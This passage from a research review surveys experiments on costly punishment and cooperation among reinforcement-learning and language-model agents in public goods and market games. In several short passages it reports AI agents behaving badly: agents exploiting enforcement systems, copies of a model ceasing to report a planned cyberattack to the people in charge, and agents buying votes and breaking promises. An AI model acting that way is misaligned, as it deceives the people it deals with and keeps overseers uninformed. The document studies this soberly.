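But the punisher is learning too, and it pays the fee long before it sees any benefit. Suppose that a punisher in the group of five pays 0.3 to fine a defector, and that this makes the defector one percentage point more likely to contribute in every later round. Each contribution is worth 0.6 to the punisher, so the fine earns it an average of 0.006 a round. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, these gains add up to 0.054, far less than the fee. With d = 0.99, they add up to 0.59, which is more than the fee. But the agent would still have to detect a gain of 0.006 a round in a reward that changes by 0.6, a hundred times as much, whenever any co-player switches between contributing and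 defecting.

Agents that learn by reinforcement must work out which earlier action produced a reward. This credit assignment problem makes second-order free riding more likely. In the earlier models, a cooperator that did not punish had to appear by mutation, and others had to copy it. A learning punisher can stop punishing on its own, because it earns more in the rounds when it happens not to punish. When a defector reforms, everyone in the group benefits, so an agent can learn little from its rewards about whether its own fines were needed.

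### Poisonous berries and a pointless taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early simulation that used punishment to solve a different credit assignment problem. Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, move around a grid for 1,000 time steps and eat berries worth 4 points each. Berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, in which case the agent firing loses 20 points and the target loses 35. The agents see only the coloured pixels around them and start out acting at random.

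Without any rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time it took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries, and its rewards did not show which one had caused the harm. Discounting of future losses was not the main obstacle, because the agents' discount factor of 0.99 gives a loss 100 steps away more than a third of its full weight.

In a second version, the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the others saw it change colour, and any agent that hit this marked agent with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The agents first learned not to fire at unmarked agents, then to hit marked ones, and only then to leave the berry alone. Each of these punishments lowered the group's total score by 20 points, about as much as a poisoned agent loses over its next seven berries. Once the agents had learned the taboo, the group still earned more than without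 it.

The third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents then learned more quickly to avoid the poison, and in the middle of training the group earned more than with the useful taboo alone. The difference was significant in three of ten stretches of training, or two after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but an agent must learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on, and better enforcement then makes both taboos easier to learn. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.39 with both taboos, which was not significant, against −0.79 with only the useful one). Köster and colleagues also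 put trained agents one at a time in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more readily.

The higher total reward did not last, perhaps because enforcing a useless rule kept reducing the group's reward. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reports that some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, while those with two did not.

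The idea of useful "silly rules" came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), where such rules help agents judge whether their group enforces its rules at all. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea with agents that learn what their group disapproves of by watching whom it punishes, and that have a built-in motive to punish accordingly. In the berry simulation, by contrast, the environment determines what is taboo. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used silly rules to test language models, which copied a group's irrelevant habits along with the rules it enforced.

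The berry simulation does not explain altruistic punishment, because punishers gain 15 points for each marked agent they hit. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied this reward. The same reward would lead agents to enforce a harmful taboo just as readily.

### Taking the reward away

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested what happens when agents no longer gain by punishing. They note that berries were plentiful in the earlier simulation, so agents never had to choose between their own interest and the group's. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

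Each population has five agents. At the start of an episode, every agent gets a partner for ten rounds, either assigned at random or chosen by reputation. After each round, agents can use direct punishment, third-party punishment, or both. In direct punishment, partners decide whether to punish each other. In third-party punishment, two agents outside the pair each decide whether to punish one of the partners.

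Each agent has separate neural networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing, all trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. The punishing network takes only the two players' last moves as input. An agent's public reputation rises by 1 when it cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector, and falls by 1 when it defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator.

Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target defected, the punisher also receives a reward of 7 in one version and 12 in the other, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner choice, and ran every combination 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

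When punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3, agents in all six combinations failed to learn to punish, and the populations ended in defection. Partner choice was supposed to compensate punishers, since a good reputation can attract more partners. Extra partners are probably worth little while everyone defects, because they will defect against the punisher too.

When punishing a defector meant a net gain of 2, all six combinations led to cooperation. They differed in how much the agents cooperated and earned by the end.

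| Punishment | Cooperation | Total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, random partners | Lowest | Second highest | Disappeared |
| Direct, chosen partners | Slightly higher | Highest | Disappeared |
| Third-party, random or chosen partners | Higher | Lower | Continued |
| Both kinds, random or chosen partners | Highest | Lowest | Continued |

The differences in cooperation were small. Direct punishment with chosen partners ranked second to last, with about 10 per cent of agents defecting. The ranking by total reward was nearly the reverse, mainly because of mistaken punishment. Punishing a defector lowers the population's total by 1 (10 + 3 − 12), while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13.

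Agents using direct punishment often punished cooperators in the first 140 or so episodes, and defection remained common until about episode 350. But with so many defectors to learn from, they eventually punished only defectors. By episode 475, they were punishing less than agents in any other combination.

With third-party punishment, cooperation rose much sooner, but some punishment of cooperators continued. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. This explanation seems incomplete, since an agent loses 10 every time it punishes a cooperator and could learn from that alone.

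The totals also make punishment look better than it is. The punisher's reward of 12 is four times what the target loses, so most of it comes from outside the population. Without this reward, punishing a defector would lower the total by 13, the same as punishing a cooperator.

Partner choice made cooperation steadier under direct punishment. With random partners, cooperation rose and fell in small cycles after episode 750. Punishment declined when few defectors were left, free riding then increased, and punishment returned. With third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed the rise of cooperation, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. In every combination, agents learned to choose cooperators as partners but did not generally prefer punishers.

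More information about reputation sometimes reduced cooperation. When the punishing network could also see reputations, defection took over under both kinds of punishment. When reputation depended only on how agents punished, cooperation rose faster for about 500 episodes but then fell well behind. Without punishment or partner choice, all agents ended up defecting even though they could see past moves and reputations, information that can be enough to sustain cooperation in evolutionary models. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like those of five.

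Cooperation can depend on punishment even when agents have learned from a shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained this way. The model contributed 94 to 97 per cent of its endowment in a public goods game with punishment, but without punishment it contributed only 31 per cent at one point in training.

### Punishing by formula

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, consider it unrealistic to reward punishers. Their agents always pay for the punishment they impose, and a formula sets the fine in three steps:

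1. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward most. The network gives every possible action a probability, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
2. The most harmful action brings the full fine, and other defections bring a smaller one in proportion to their probabilities. The punisher's fee shrinks by the same proportion.
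3. The probability of punishing a defection starts at 1. It then falls according to the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection.

In a public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing paid the full fine. An agent that contributed 0.1 paid 79 per cent of it, one that contributed 0.2 paid 70 per cent, and one that contributed fully paid nothing. The third step limits spending on punishing opponents that don't change their behaviour. If an opponent always defects, the probability of punishing it drops to a half by the fourth period and a tenth by the twelfth.

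Tang and colleagues also analyse the public goods game with the usual values (groups of five, c = 1 and r = 3). A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and avoids a fine of β from each of its four co-players. A player therefore does better by contributing if 0.6 − 1 + 4β > 0, or β > 0.1. In their simulations, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every fee they tried, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 was enough only if the fee was no higher than 0.4.

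The fee does not appear in this condition because every agent has to punish. Agents learn how to play and which actions harm them, but the formula determines whether they punish. They cannot learn to avoid the fee by leaving punishment to others, so the method excludes second-order free riders by design.

Tang and colleagues then tested the method in four games played on a grid, always setting the fee equal to the full fine. The table shows the agents' combined reward, excluding fines and fees. In the "always punish" version, the probability of punishing a defection stays at 1. In the last column, an untrained network decides what counts as defection.

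| Game | How an agent defects | Adaptive | Always punish | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, 2 agents | Takes the other's coin, gaining 1 and costing the other 2 | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Leaves others to clear snow, which costs 4 and gives everyone 6 | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt, 4 agents | Hunts a hare worth 1 instead of helping to hunt a stag worth 10 | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
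| Foraging, 12 agents | Takes a forbidden berry worth 4, which cuts the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1 | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Letting agents adjust their probability of punishment raised the reward by less than 0.14 per cent in every game. Agents soon learned to avoid fines, so there was little defection left to punish whether or not the probability could change. The adjustment did matter against programmed opponents that ignored fines, because the adaptive agent gradually stopped punishing them, while an agent with a fixed probability kept losing reward by punishing them. Recognising defection mattered far more, because agents with an untrained network earned almost nothing in two of the games.

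The method also did better than seven others in all four games. These included ordinary independent learners that could also punish, and a method called D3C, in which agents mix their own rewards with those of others. D3C did well in the first three games but worse than the ordinary learners in foraging. The comparison partly shows the advantage of compulsory punishment, because the ordinary learners had to discover the benefits of punishing for themselves.

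Two of the other methods gave agents an extra reward for punishing. With one, both agents in the coin game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Rewarding punishment made cooperation possible in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, but it can also keep agents from learning the game.

### Learners with little room for abuse

These simulations give agents few ways to benefit from misusing punishment. In the berry game and the prisoner's dilemma, the environment determines who deserves punishment, and an agent that punishes anyone else takes an immediate loss. Agents may punish cooperators by mistake, but unlike the loners in Rand and Nowak's model, they have little reason to do it as a strategy. Tang and colleagues' agents judge defection by how much it reduces their own reward. This works when defection hurts everyone, but if food were scarce, they might fine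 a competitor for reaching it first.

Retaliation is also mostly impossible. Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishing network gets no information about who punished whom, and Tang and colleagues' formula depends only on moves in the game. Köster and colleagues' agents can punish a punisher in return, but they lose 20 points unless the punisher is marked too.

Defectors might still learn to exploit the adaptive formula. An agent that kept defecting through the first dozen periods would face few fines afterwards, much as stubborn defectors outlast the punishers in Wolff's model. The learning opponents that Tang and colleagues tested became more cooperative instead. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, even without training or instructions to do so.

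## Punishment among language-model agents

A language model can play a public goods game without being trained to. A researcher writes the rules into a prompt, the model replies with the number of tokens it contributes, and a program works out the payoffs and adds them to the next round's prompt. If the game has a punishment stage, the researcher uses another prompt to list what each co-player contributed and ask how many tokens the model will spend to lower their payoffs. Each player runs separately with its own history, and usually all the players are copies of the same model.

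These experiments cost little to run, but their results are hard to interpret. Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, as in the earlier agent-based models, but here the payoff is only a number in a text, and how much it influences the agent depends partly on the prompt. Some researchers instruct agents to maximise their own earnings, while others give them no goal. The language models' training data also very likely includes accounts of Fehr and Gächter's experiment and its successors, so a model that punishes free riders may be reproducing a result it learned from that data. Any reason it gives is also generated text and may not describe what led to the choice.

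### A choice between two institutions

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose in every round between two versions of a public goods game. Members of the sanctioning institution could punish or reward one another after contributing, while members of the sanction-free institution could not. By the final periods, about 93 per cent of participants chose the sanctioning institution. Hauert and colleagues cited the experiment as a sign that people will accept punishment voluntarily.

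In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven language-model agents the same choice of institution. The experiments ran between January and March 2025, and each game lasted 15 rounds. Each round, agents received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the program multiplied each institution's pot by 1.6 and divided it among that institution's members. In the sanctioning institution, agents could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. The prompts set no goal. The labels of the other agents changed every round, so no agent could feud with a particular opponent.

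| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning | Punishment tokens per reward token | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% (final periods) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
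| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They contributed less than the other four models, and o1-mini often argued that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason harder. The figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview also come from single runs, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. It is safest to conclude only that two OpenAI model series of that period cooperated poorly in this game, as later reasoning models may behave differently.

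The table is weaker evidence about punishment than the design suggests. Every game included a sanctioning institution, so there is no comparison with groups that could not punish. The most cooperative models also hardly punished. People spent more on punishment than on rewards, while every model spent more on rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the terms of punishment for Llama-3.3-70B, with one run for each variation. It contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment token took only 1 token from the target instead of 3, and 18.5 when each punishment cost 3 tokens instead of 1. Since its contributions barely changed, the threat of fines probably had little effect on them.

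Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys 4 (the 1 spent and the 3 taken). Without punishment, an agent's average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed. Compared with that baseline, punishment cost GPT-4o's groups about 0.2 tokens per agent per round, GPT-4o-mini's 7.5 and high-effort o3-mini's 10.6. High-effort o3-mini agents contributed more than half their endowment, but on average they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini also earned less than two of the reasoning models that contributed far less.

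Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the agents gave. It found moral considerations in 35 per cent of the reasons that the four models without special reasoning training gave for punishing or rewarding, but in only 1 per cent of their reasons for contributing. The moral reasons appealed to fairness or duty, while the reasons for contributing were mostly about payoffs and encouraging cooperation. This difference may only reflect how people write about sanctions and contributions.

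### Fines that did not raise contributions

To measure the effect of punishment, researchers need to run the same game with and without it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, draft of June 2026) made this comparison with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The game follows the one Herrmann and colleagues used in 16 cities, with 20 tokens a round and anonymous fines.

| Players | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed | The same, first round only |
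|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – | – |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of every Qwen model. Three of the models also punished high contributors more than low ones, as some of the students in Herrmann and colleagues' study did. Only the largest model clearly aimed its fines at low contributors, and its contributions did not rise either, so fining the wrong agents alone doesn't explain why punishment failed to raise the models' contributions.

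To test whether the word "punishment" put the models off, Teo also called the same fine a deduction, a fee or points. The main comparison used "deduction". No wording had a consistent effect across model sizes. The only increase was a small one with "fee", where the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.0 tokens, compared with 15.6 without a punishment stage.

The absence of retaliation is harder to interpret. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. Teo concludes that the models that punish contributors do so by reflex, because they already do it in round one, before any agent has been fined. This holds for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model began by punishing low contributors and only later punished high ones.

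The prompts in Teo's appendix suggest a simpler explanation. The prompt for the punishment decision lists only that round's contributions, so an agent had no record of earlier fines. None of the printed contribution prompts mentions a punishment stage, and the printed history gives only contributions and earnings. If the agents in the punishment version saw the same text, a fined agent would have seen its earnings fall without seeing why. People in the original experiments knew about the fines in advance and knew when they had been fined. The comparison may therefore show how agents respond to unexplained losses more than to punishment.

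Teo's own explanation draws on level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player picks without strategy, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. In Teo's account, a model retrieves a level of play that suits the type of game and sticks to it. Some of the evidence supports this. When told what the others would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by about half a token for each token of theirs, much as people do. Over ten rounds, though, contributions in the game without punishment stayed flat or rose at every model size, while people's fell by 0.9 tokens a round. A model that plays this way might not respond to fines even if the prompt explained them.

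### A model that contributed when others could punish

*Avalon-M1* (November 2026) reports a very different result. The developers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies under a shared reward, on tasks such as building software and analysing data. They then tested versions saved at different points in training on games the model had not been trained on.

Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81 per cent of the endowment after 100 training steps and fell to 31 per cent after 150. They recovered only to 50–53 per cent by the end of training, at step 200, which was about the same as at step 50. Every version started generously, but in the later ones giving broke down as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. With a punishment stage, contributions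 stayed at 94–97 per cent throughout training.

This resembles the pattern in people. Avalon-M1 may differ from Qwen partly because its cooperation broke down without punishment. Most of the 12-token gain in people comes from preventing such a decline, since they end at 3 tokens without punishment. The Qwen models ended at 8 to 16 tokens without punishment, so they had less of a decline to prevent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model could have contributed 12 more tokens and did not.

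Another possible reason is that a threat only works on agents that know about it. Avalon-M1's contributions were so high that few agents can have needed punishing, which suggests that the threat itself kept contributions high. In Teo's experiment, nothing in the printed contribution prompts would have made fines a threat. The models also differ in size, age and training, and no experiment has changed these one at a time. Training on a shared reward is an especially doubtful explanation, because punishment already had an effect at step 50, and more training temporarily made the model less cooperative without punishment.

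A model that contributes a lot under threat of punishment may still be unwilling to enforce rules itself. In a separate test, other agents pressed copies of Avalon-M1 to join a cyberattack. No copy took part at any stage of training, but the share of runs in which one reported the plan to the people in charge fell from 77 per cent at step 50 to zero by step 186. Agents that follow a rule but leave others to enforce it behave like second-order free riders, although reporting someone differs from paying to fine them. The developers suggest that training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this.

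### Who pays to punish

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) examines who bears the burden of punishing others when each agent is told that its only goal is to maximise its own utility. In the simulation, 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. Making a unit lowers an agent's utility by 1, and consuming a unit of a needed good raises it by 3. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or take the goods without delivering its own.

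All agents could send messages. Ng and Shen compared seven additions to this basic market over 200 rounds. One addition, costly sanctions, let any agent anonymously spend 1 unit to take 3 from another. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programmed agents that always cheated, until these made up nearly half the market. The figures below are the honest agents' average utility, added up over the rounds.

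| Market | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

The market with costly sanctions did worst of the eight. Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding, meaning that self-interested agents left the punishing to others. That may explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why they did so much harm. If no agent had paid for sanctions, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. Yet it was far behind even in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived.

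The agents may have punished too much. The gap in those 50 rounds is 129 units, or about 2.6 per agent per round. Each unit spent on sanctions destroys 4 in total, so average spending of 0.65 units per agent per round would explain the whole gap. The threat of anonymous punishment might also have discouraged trade. Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so chance could explain part of the gap. In another of their single runs, hostile agents meant to damage the market left honest agents 14 per cent better off.

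The mediator did best because it prevented cheating instead of punishing it. If both sides handed a trade over to it, neither could keep the other's goods. No agent had to give up any of its own payoff to punish a cheat, so there was no second-order problem. A mediator only works for exchanges that a third party can carry out, which rules out many public goods.

### When a manager holds the power

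One way to settle who spends tokens on punishment is to give one agent the job. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, did this in a public goods game with groups of five, run in June 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. A manager sees what everyone contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 from the member punished or gives 3 to the member rewarded, and the manager's own payoff falls by whatever it spends. Only the manager can punish, so ordinary members have no punishing to shirk.

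In groups without a manager or any communication, Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of cases and Qwen Plus in none. With a manager, Grok 3 contributed in 100 per cent of cases and Qwen Plus in 56 to 76 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also send messages. In another of their experiments, messages alone raised contributions to 95 per cent for Grok 3 and 62 per cent for Qwen Plus, so the manager may have added very little.

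Mixed groups offer a fairer comparison, because their five different models could always send messages. With an elected manager, they cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of their choices. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, and by only half a point in the mix that did not. In the mixes with both Qwen Plus and Grok 3, these two were contributing almost nothing by round 20. But a group of four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one Qwen Plus kept cooperation at 99.5 per cent without a manager. Enforcement seems to matter most when a group has more than one free rider, though removing the manager removed rewards as well as punishments.

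All these percentages count giving even one token as cooperation. With Qwen Plus as their manager, Claude agents cooperated 100 per cent of the time but gave only 10 of their 20 tokens, while under Claude or Grok 3 they gave nearly all 20. Results also varied considerably between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment without managers or messages, and 55.5 per cent in another described the same way. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setting five times and give no measure of variation.

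Concentrating the power to punish in an elected manager also caused problems. Elections took place every five rounds, and candidates could send voters private messages beforehand. When managers received no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. When managers received 5 tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o did. Only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace were kept. Elections also did little to hold managers to account. Groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Challengers tended to split the opposing vote.

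Secrecy may also have made some models less honest. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never broke a promise to contribute. When the manager acted anonymously, they broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of their promises. DeepSeek V3 kept all of its promises under both arrangements, and Qwen Plus broke about 21 per cent under both. The three increases are small enough to be due to chance, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about gaps of a few percentage points.

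### Norms that agents write themselves

In all these games, the researchers decided what counted as cooperation, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) left that to the agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fish in a shared lake, where the stock regrows after each round, and need a fixed amount of food to survive. The prompts leave out how catches affect the stock. In each round, the agents decide how hard to fish, see how some of the others have done, and may give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a norm in ordinary language, and the group votes on which proposal to adopt. Some agents start out altruistic, with norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others start out selfish.

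When fish were scarce, populations of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started with altruistic norms. When fish were plentiful, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting norms. DeepSeek-R1 cautiously raised its fishing targets over time, while GPT-4o hardly changed them. Some populations of smaller models with altruistic norms starved because they caught too little, even though the lake was well stocked.

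Starvation of this kind shows how a well-meant norm can become harmful. The agents judge for themselves who has broken the adopted norm, and nothing limits punishment to breaches of useful norms. They could therefore punish an agent for fishing too much when the group needed to fish more, as Boyd and Richerson's argument about punishment would lead us to expect. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

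The experiments also don't show that punishment helped the language models. They removed punishment only from agents that follow fixed rules, which cooperated less and used up the fish faster once punishment stopped after round 15. With the language models, the experiments instead removed voting and learning from others. Populations with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Selfish populations that could vote but not learn from others lasted 38 rounds. A shared norm therefore seems to help these agents, but how much punishment contributes is unknown.

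### Can such agents stand in for people?

If language models punished as people do, researchers could test new rules on them before recruiting human participants. Teo tested the resemblance in the game without punishment by comparing the distribution of the models' contributions with that of students in St. Gallen. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size. None of the 360 combinations of settings matched the students.

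The average contribution can hide this mismatch. A group of people includes some who give everything, some who give nothing and many who wait to see what the others do. Copies of one model mostly cluster around a single choice, and more randomness in their answers only widens the cluster. Differences between players matter even more for punishment. In Hauert and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depends on whether punishers are a large enough share of the population, and García and Traulsen's visible funds need only a minority of supporters. A group of identical agents is likely to contain too many punishers or none.

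The models also do not respond to some social cues that affect people. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that their opponents were people, other AI systems or a mixture of the two. Five of the six models cooperated almost equally in all three conditions, whereas group identity reliably changes how people behave in experiments.

Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because a model may simply have learned the published result. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs from their agents partly for this reason. A better test would be to have the models predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run, then run it with people.

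Mixing models and settings makes the variation in agents' choices closer to that among people. When Teo pooled different versions, the relative spread of their choices rose from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 in people. But a researcher who assembles such a group also decides how many likely punishers and free riders it contains, so the outcome depends partly on that decision, just as the results of earlier simulations depended on which strategies the modeller included.

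## Giving artificial agents a moral motive to punish

A developer who releases an agent into a shared market or workplace has to decide whether it should punish others. Köster and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing, and Tang and colleagues used a formula that left the agents no choice. A developer could also give the agent a motive, something it tries to bring about or avoid, that leads it to punish. The motive would determine whom the agent punishes, how severely, and when it stops.

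### The motive that fits laboratory behaviour

One obvious motive to give agents is whatever moves people to punish. In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette started with agents that neither contributed nor punished, and looked for a motive that would lead them to punish as much as people do. The agents play in groups of four, and each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every member, according to Hetzer and Sornette's description of an earlier version of the model in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009). An agent punishes those who contribute less than it does, spending k units for each unit of the difference, and the target loses three times what the punisher spends.

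An agent that is dissatisfied with a round changes its traits by small random amounts rather than by planning, and selection determines which changes persist. The motive only defines what dissatisfies an agent. Selfish agents, which were dissatisfied whenever they earned less than in the round before, hardly learned to punish. Agents that disliked every kind of unfairness, including unfairness in their favour, punished far more than people do. The only agents that matched human punishment well were those that were dissatisfied when they had contributed at least as much as the others but earned no more. Their median k settled at about a quarter, close to the median in three experiments on students in Zurich and Boston.

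This motive also took over when it competed with each of the alternatives in mixed populations. This is weaker evidence for a sense of fairness than it seems, because agents with the motive beat selfish ones partly by changing their behaviour less erratically, and a more patient kind of selfishness might have done better.

A machine given this motive would also reproduce the losses it causes. Suppose three such machines each contribute 20 units, and a fourth agent keeps its 20. Each machine ends with 24 units and the defector with 44. At k = 0.25, each machine then spends 5 units to take 15 from the defector. This leaves each machine with 19 and the defector with −1, and reduces the group's total from 116 to 56. The machines are poorer than before but no longer behind the defector. Even if the defector contributes everything from then on, the group needs five rounds to recover the loss.

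The human value of k would also be far too high in larger groups. An agent that holds back one unit gets 1 ahead of the others. In a group of four, the fines and fees reduce that lead by 8k, so punishment deters when k is above one eighth. In a group of 20, they reduce it by 56k, so a k of 0.02 is enough. Artificial agents that kept the human value in the larger group would punish 14 times as severely as necessary.

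Aversion to being worse off is also one-sided. A scheduling assistant that compared its user's workload with that of colleagues would penalise a colleague for skipping meetings, but not its own user. This makes the motive a poor choice for an agent meant to uphold a rule for everyone, however well it describes people.

### Moods that evolve under punishment

A motive can also evolve under punishment. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulated 100 agents that share a food supply. Each agent has a mood, a number that changes with events such as going hungry or seeing others punished. Mood affects how much an agent eats and how much eating it tolerates in others. The links between events, mood and behaviour start out random and then evolve.

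In one version of the simulation, the agents only compete for food. In the other, each agent also checks what the previous ten agents have eaten and fines those that took more than it tolerates. Each fine takes 0.6 units of energy from the offender and 0.06 from the punisher. An agent fined by ten others therefore loses 6 units, as much as it uses up in 60 rounds.

Agents that evolved under competition ate more when things were going badly. Their populations grew while food was plentiful, then exhausted it and collapsed. Agents that evolved under punishment ate less when they were losing energy or saw others being fined. Some of these populations avoided collapse, but the fines kept them very small.

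Anagnou and his co-authors suggest that such agents could eventually control one another through signals that lower mood, without the cost of fines. They did not simulate this, and they point out that agents might evolve to ignore the signals or to use them to make others leave more food. A machine with a built-in sense of guilt could be manipulated in the same way.

These agents also respond to any loss of energy as if it were a fine, so they may eat less when they are only short of food. The amount they learned to eat varied much more between populations under punishment than under competition. Their moods adapted to whatever the others tolerated, which could be too much or too little.

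### Should an agent carry out a useless threat?

A developer could give the agent a principle instead of a feeling. A consequentialist punisher fines a defector only if it expects the fine to raise the total payoff, while a retributive punisher fines a defector for defecting, whatever the effect.

In one example, a group of five agents plays ten rounds with the usual values (r = 3, c = 1, β = 1, γ = 0.3), and all of them know when the game will end. One agent is a consequentialist that contributes and can punish. The other four care only about their own payoffs.

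In the tenth and final round, a fine cannot change later behaviour, so the consequentialist will not impose one, and the others defect. In the ninth, a fine could only help by changing what happens in the tenth, where the others will defect anyway. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. The consequentialist never punishes, so the others never contribute, and the group earns 2 a round from the one contribution, or 20 in all.

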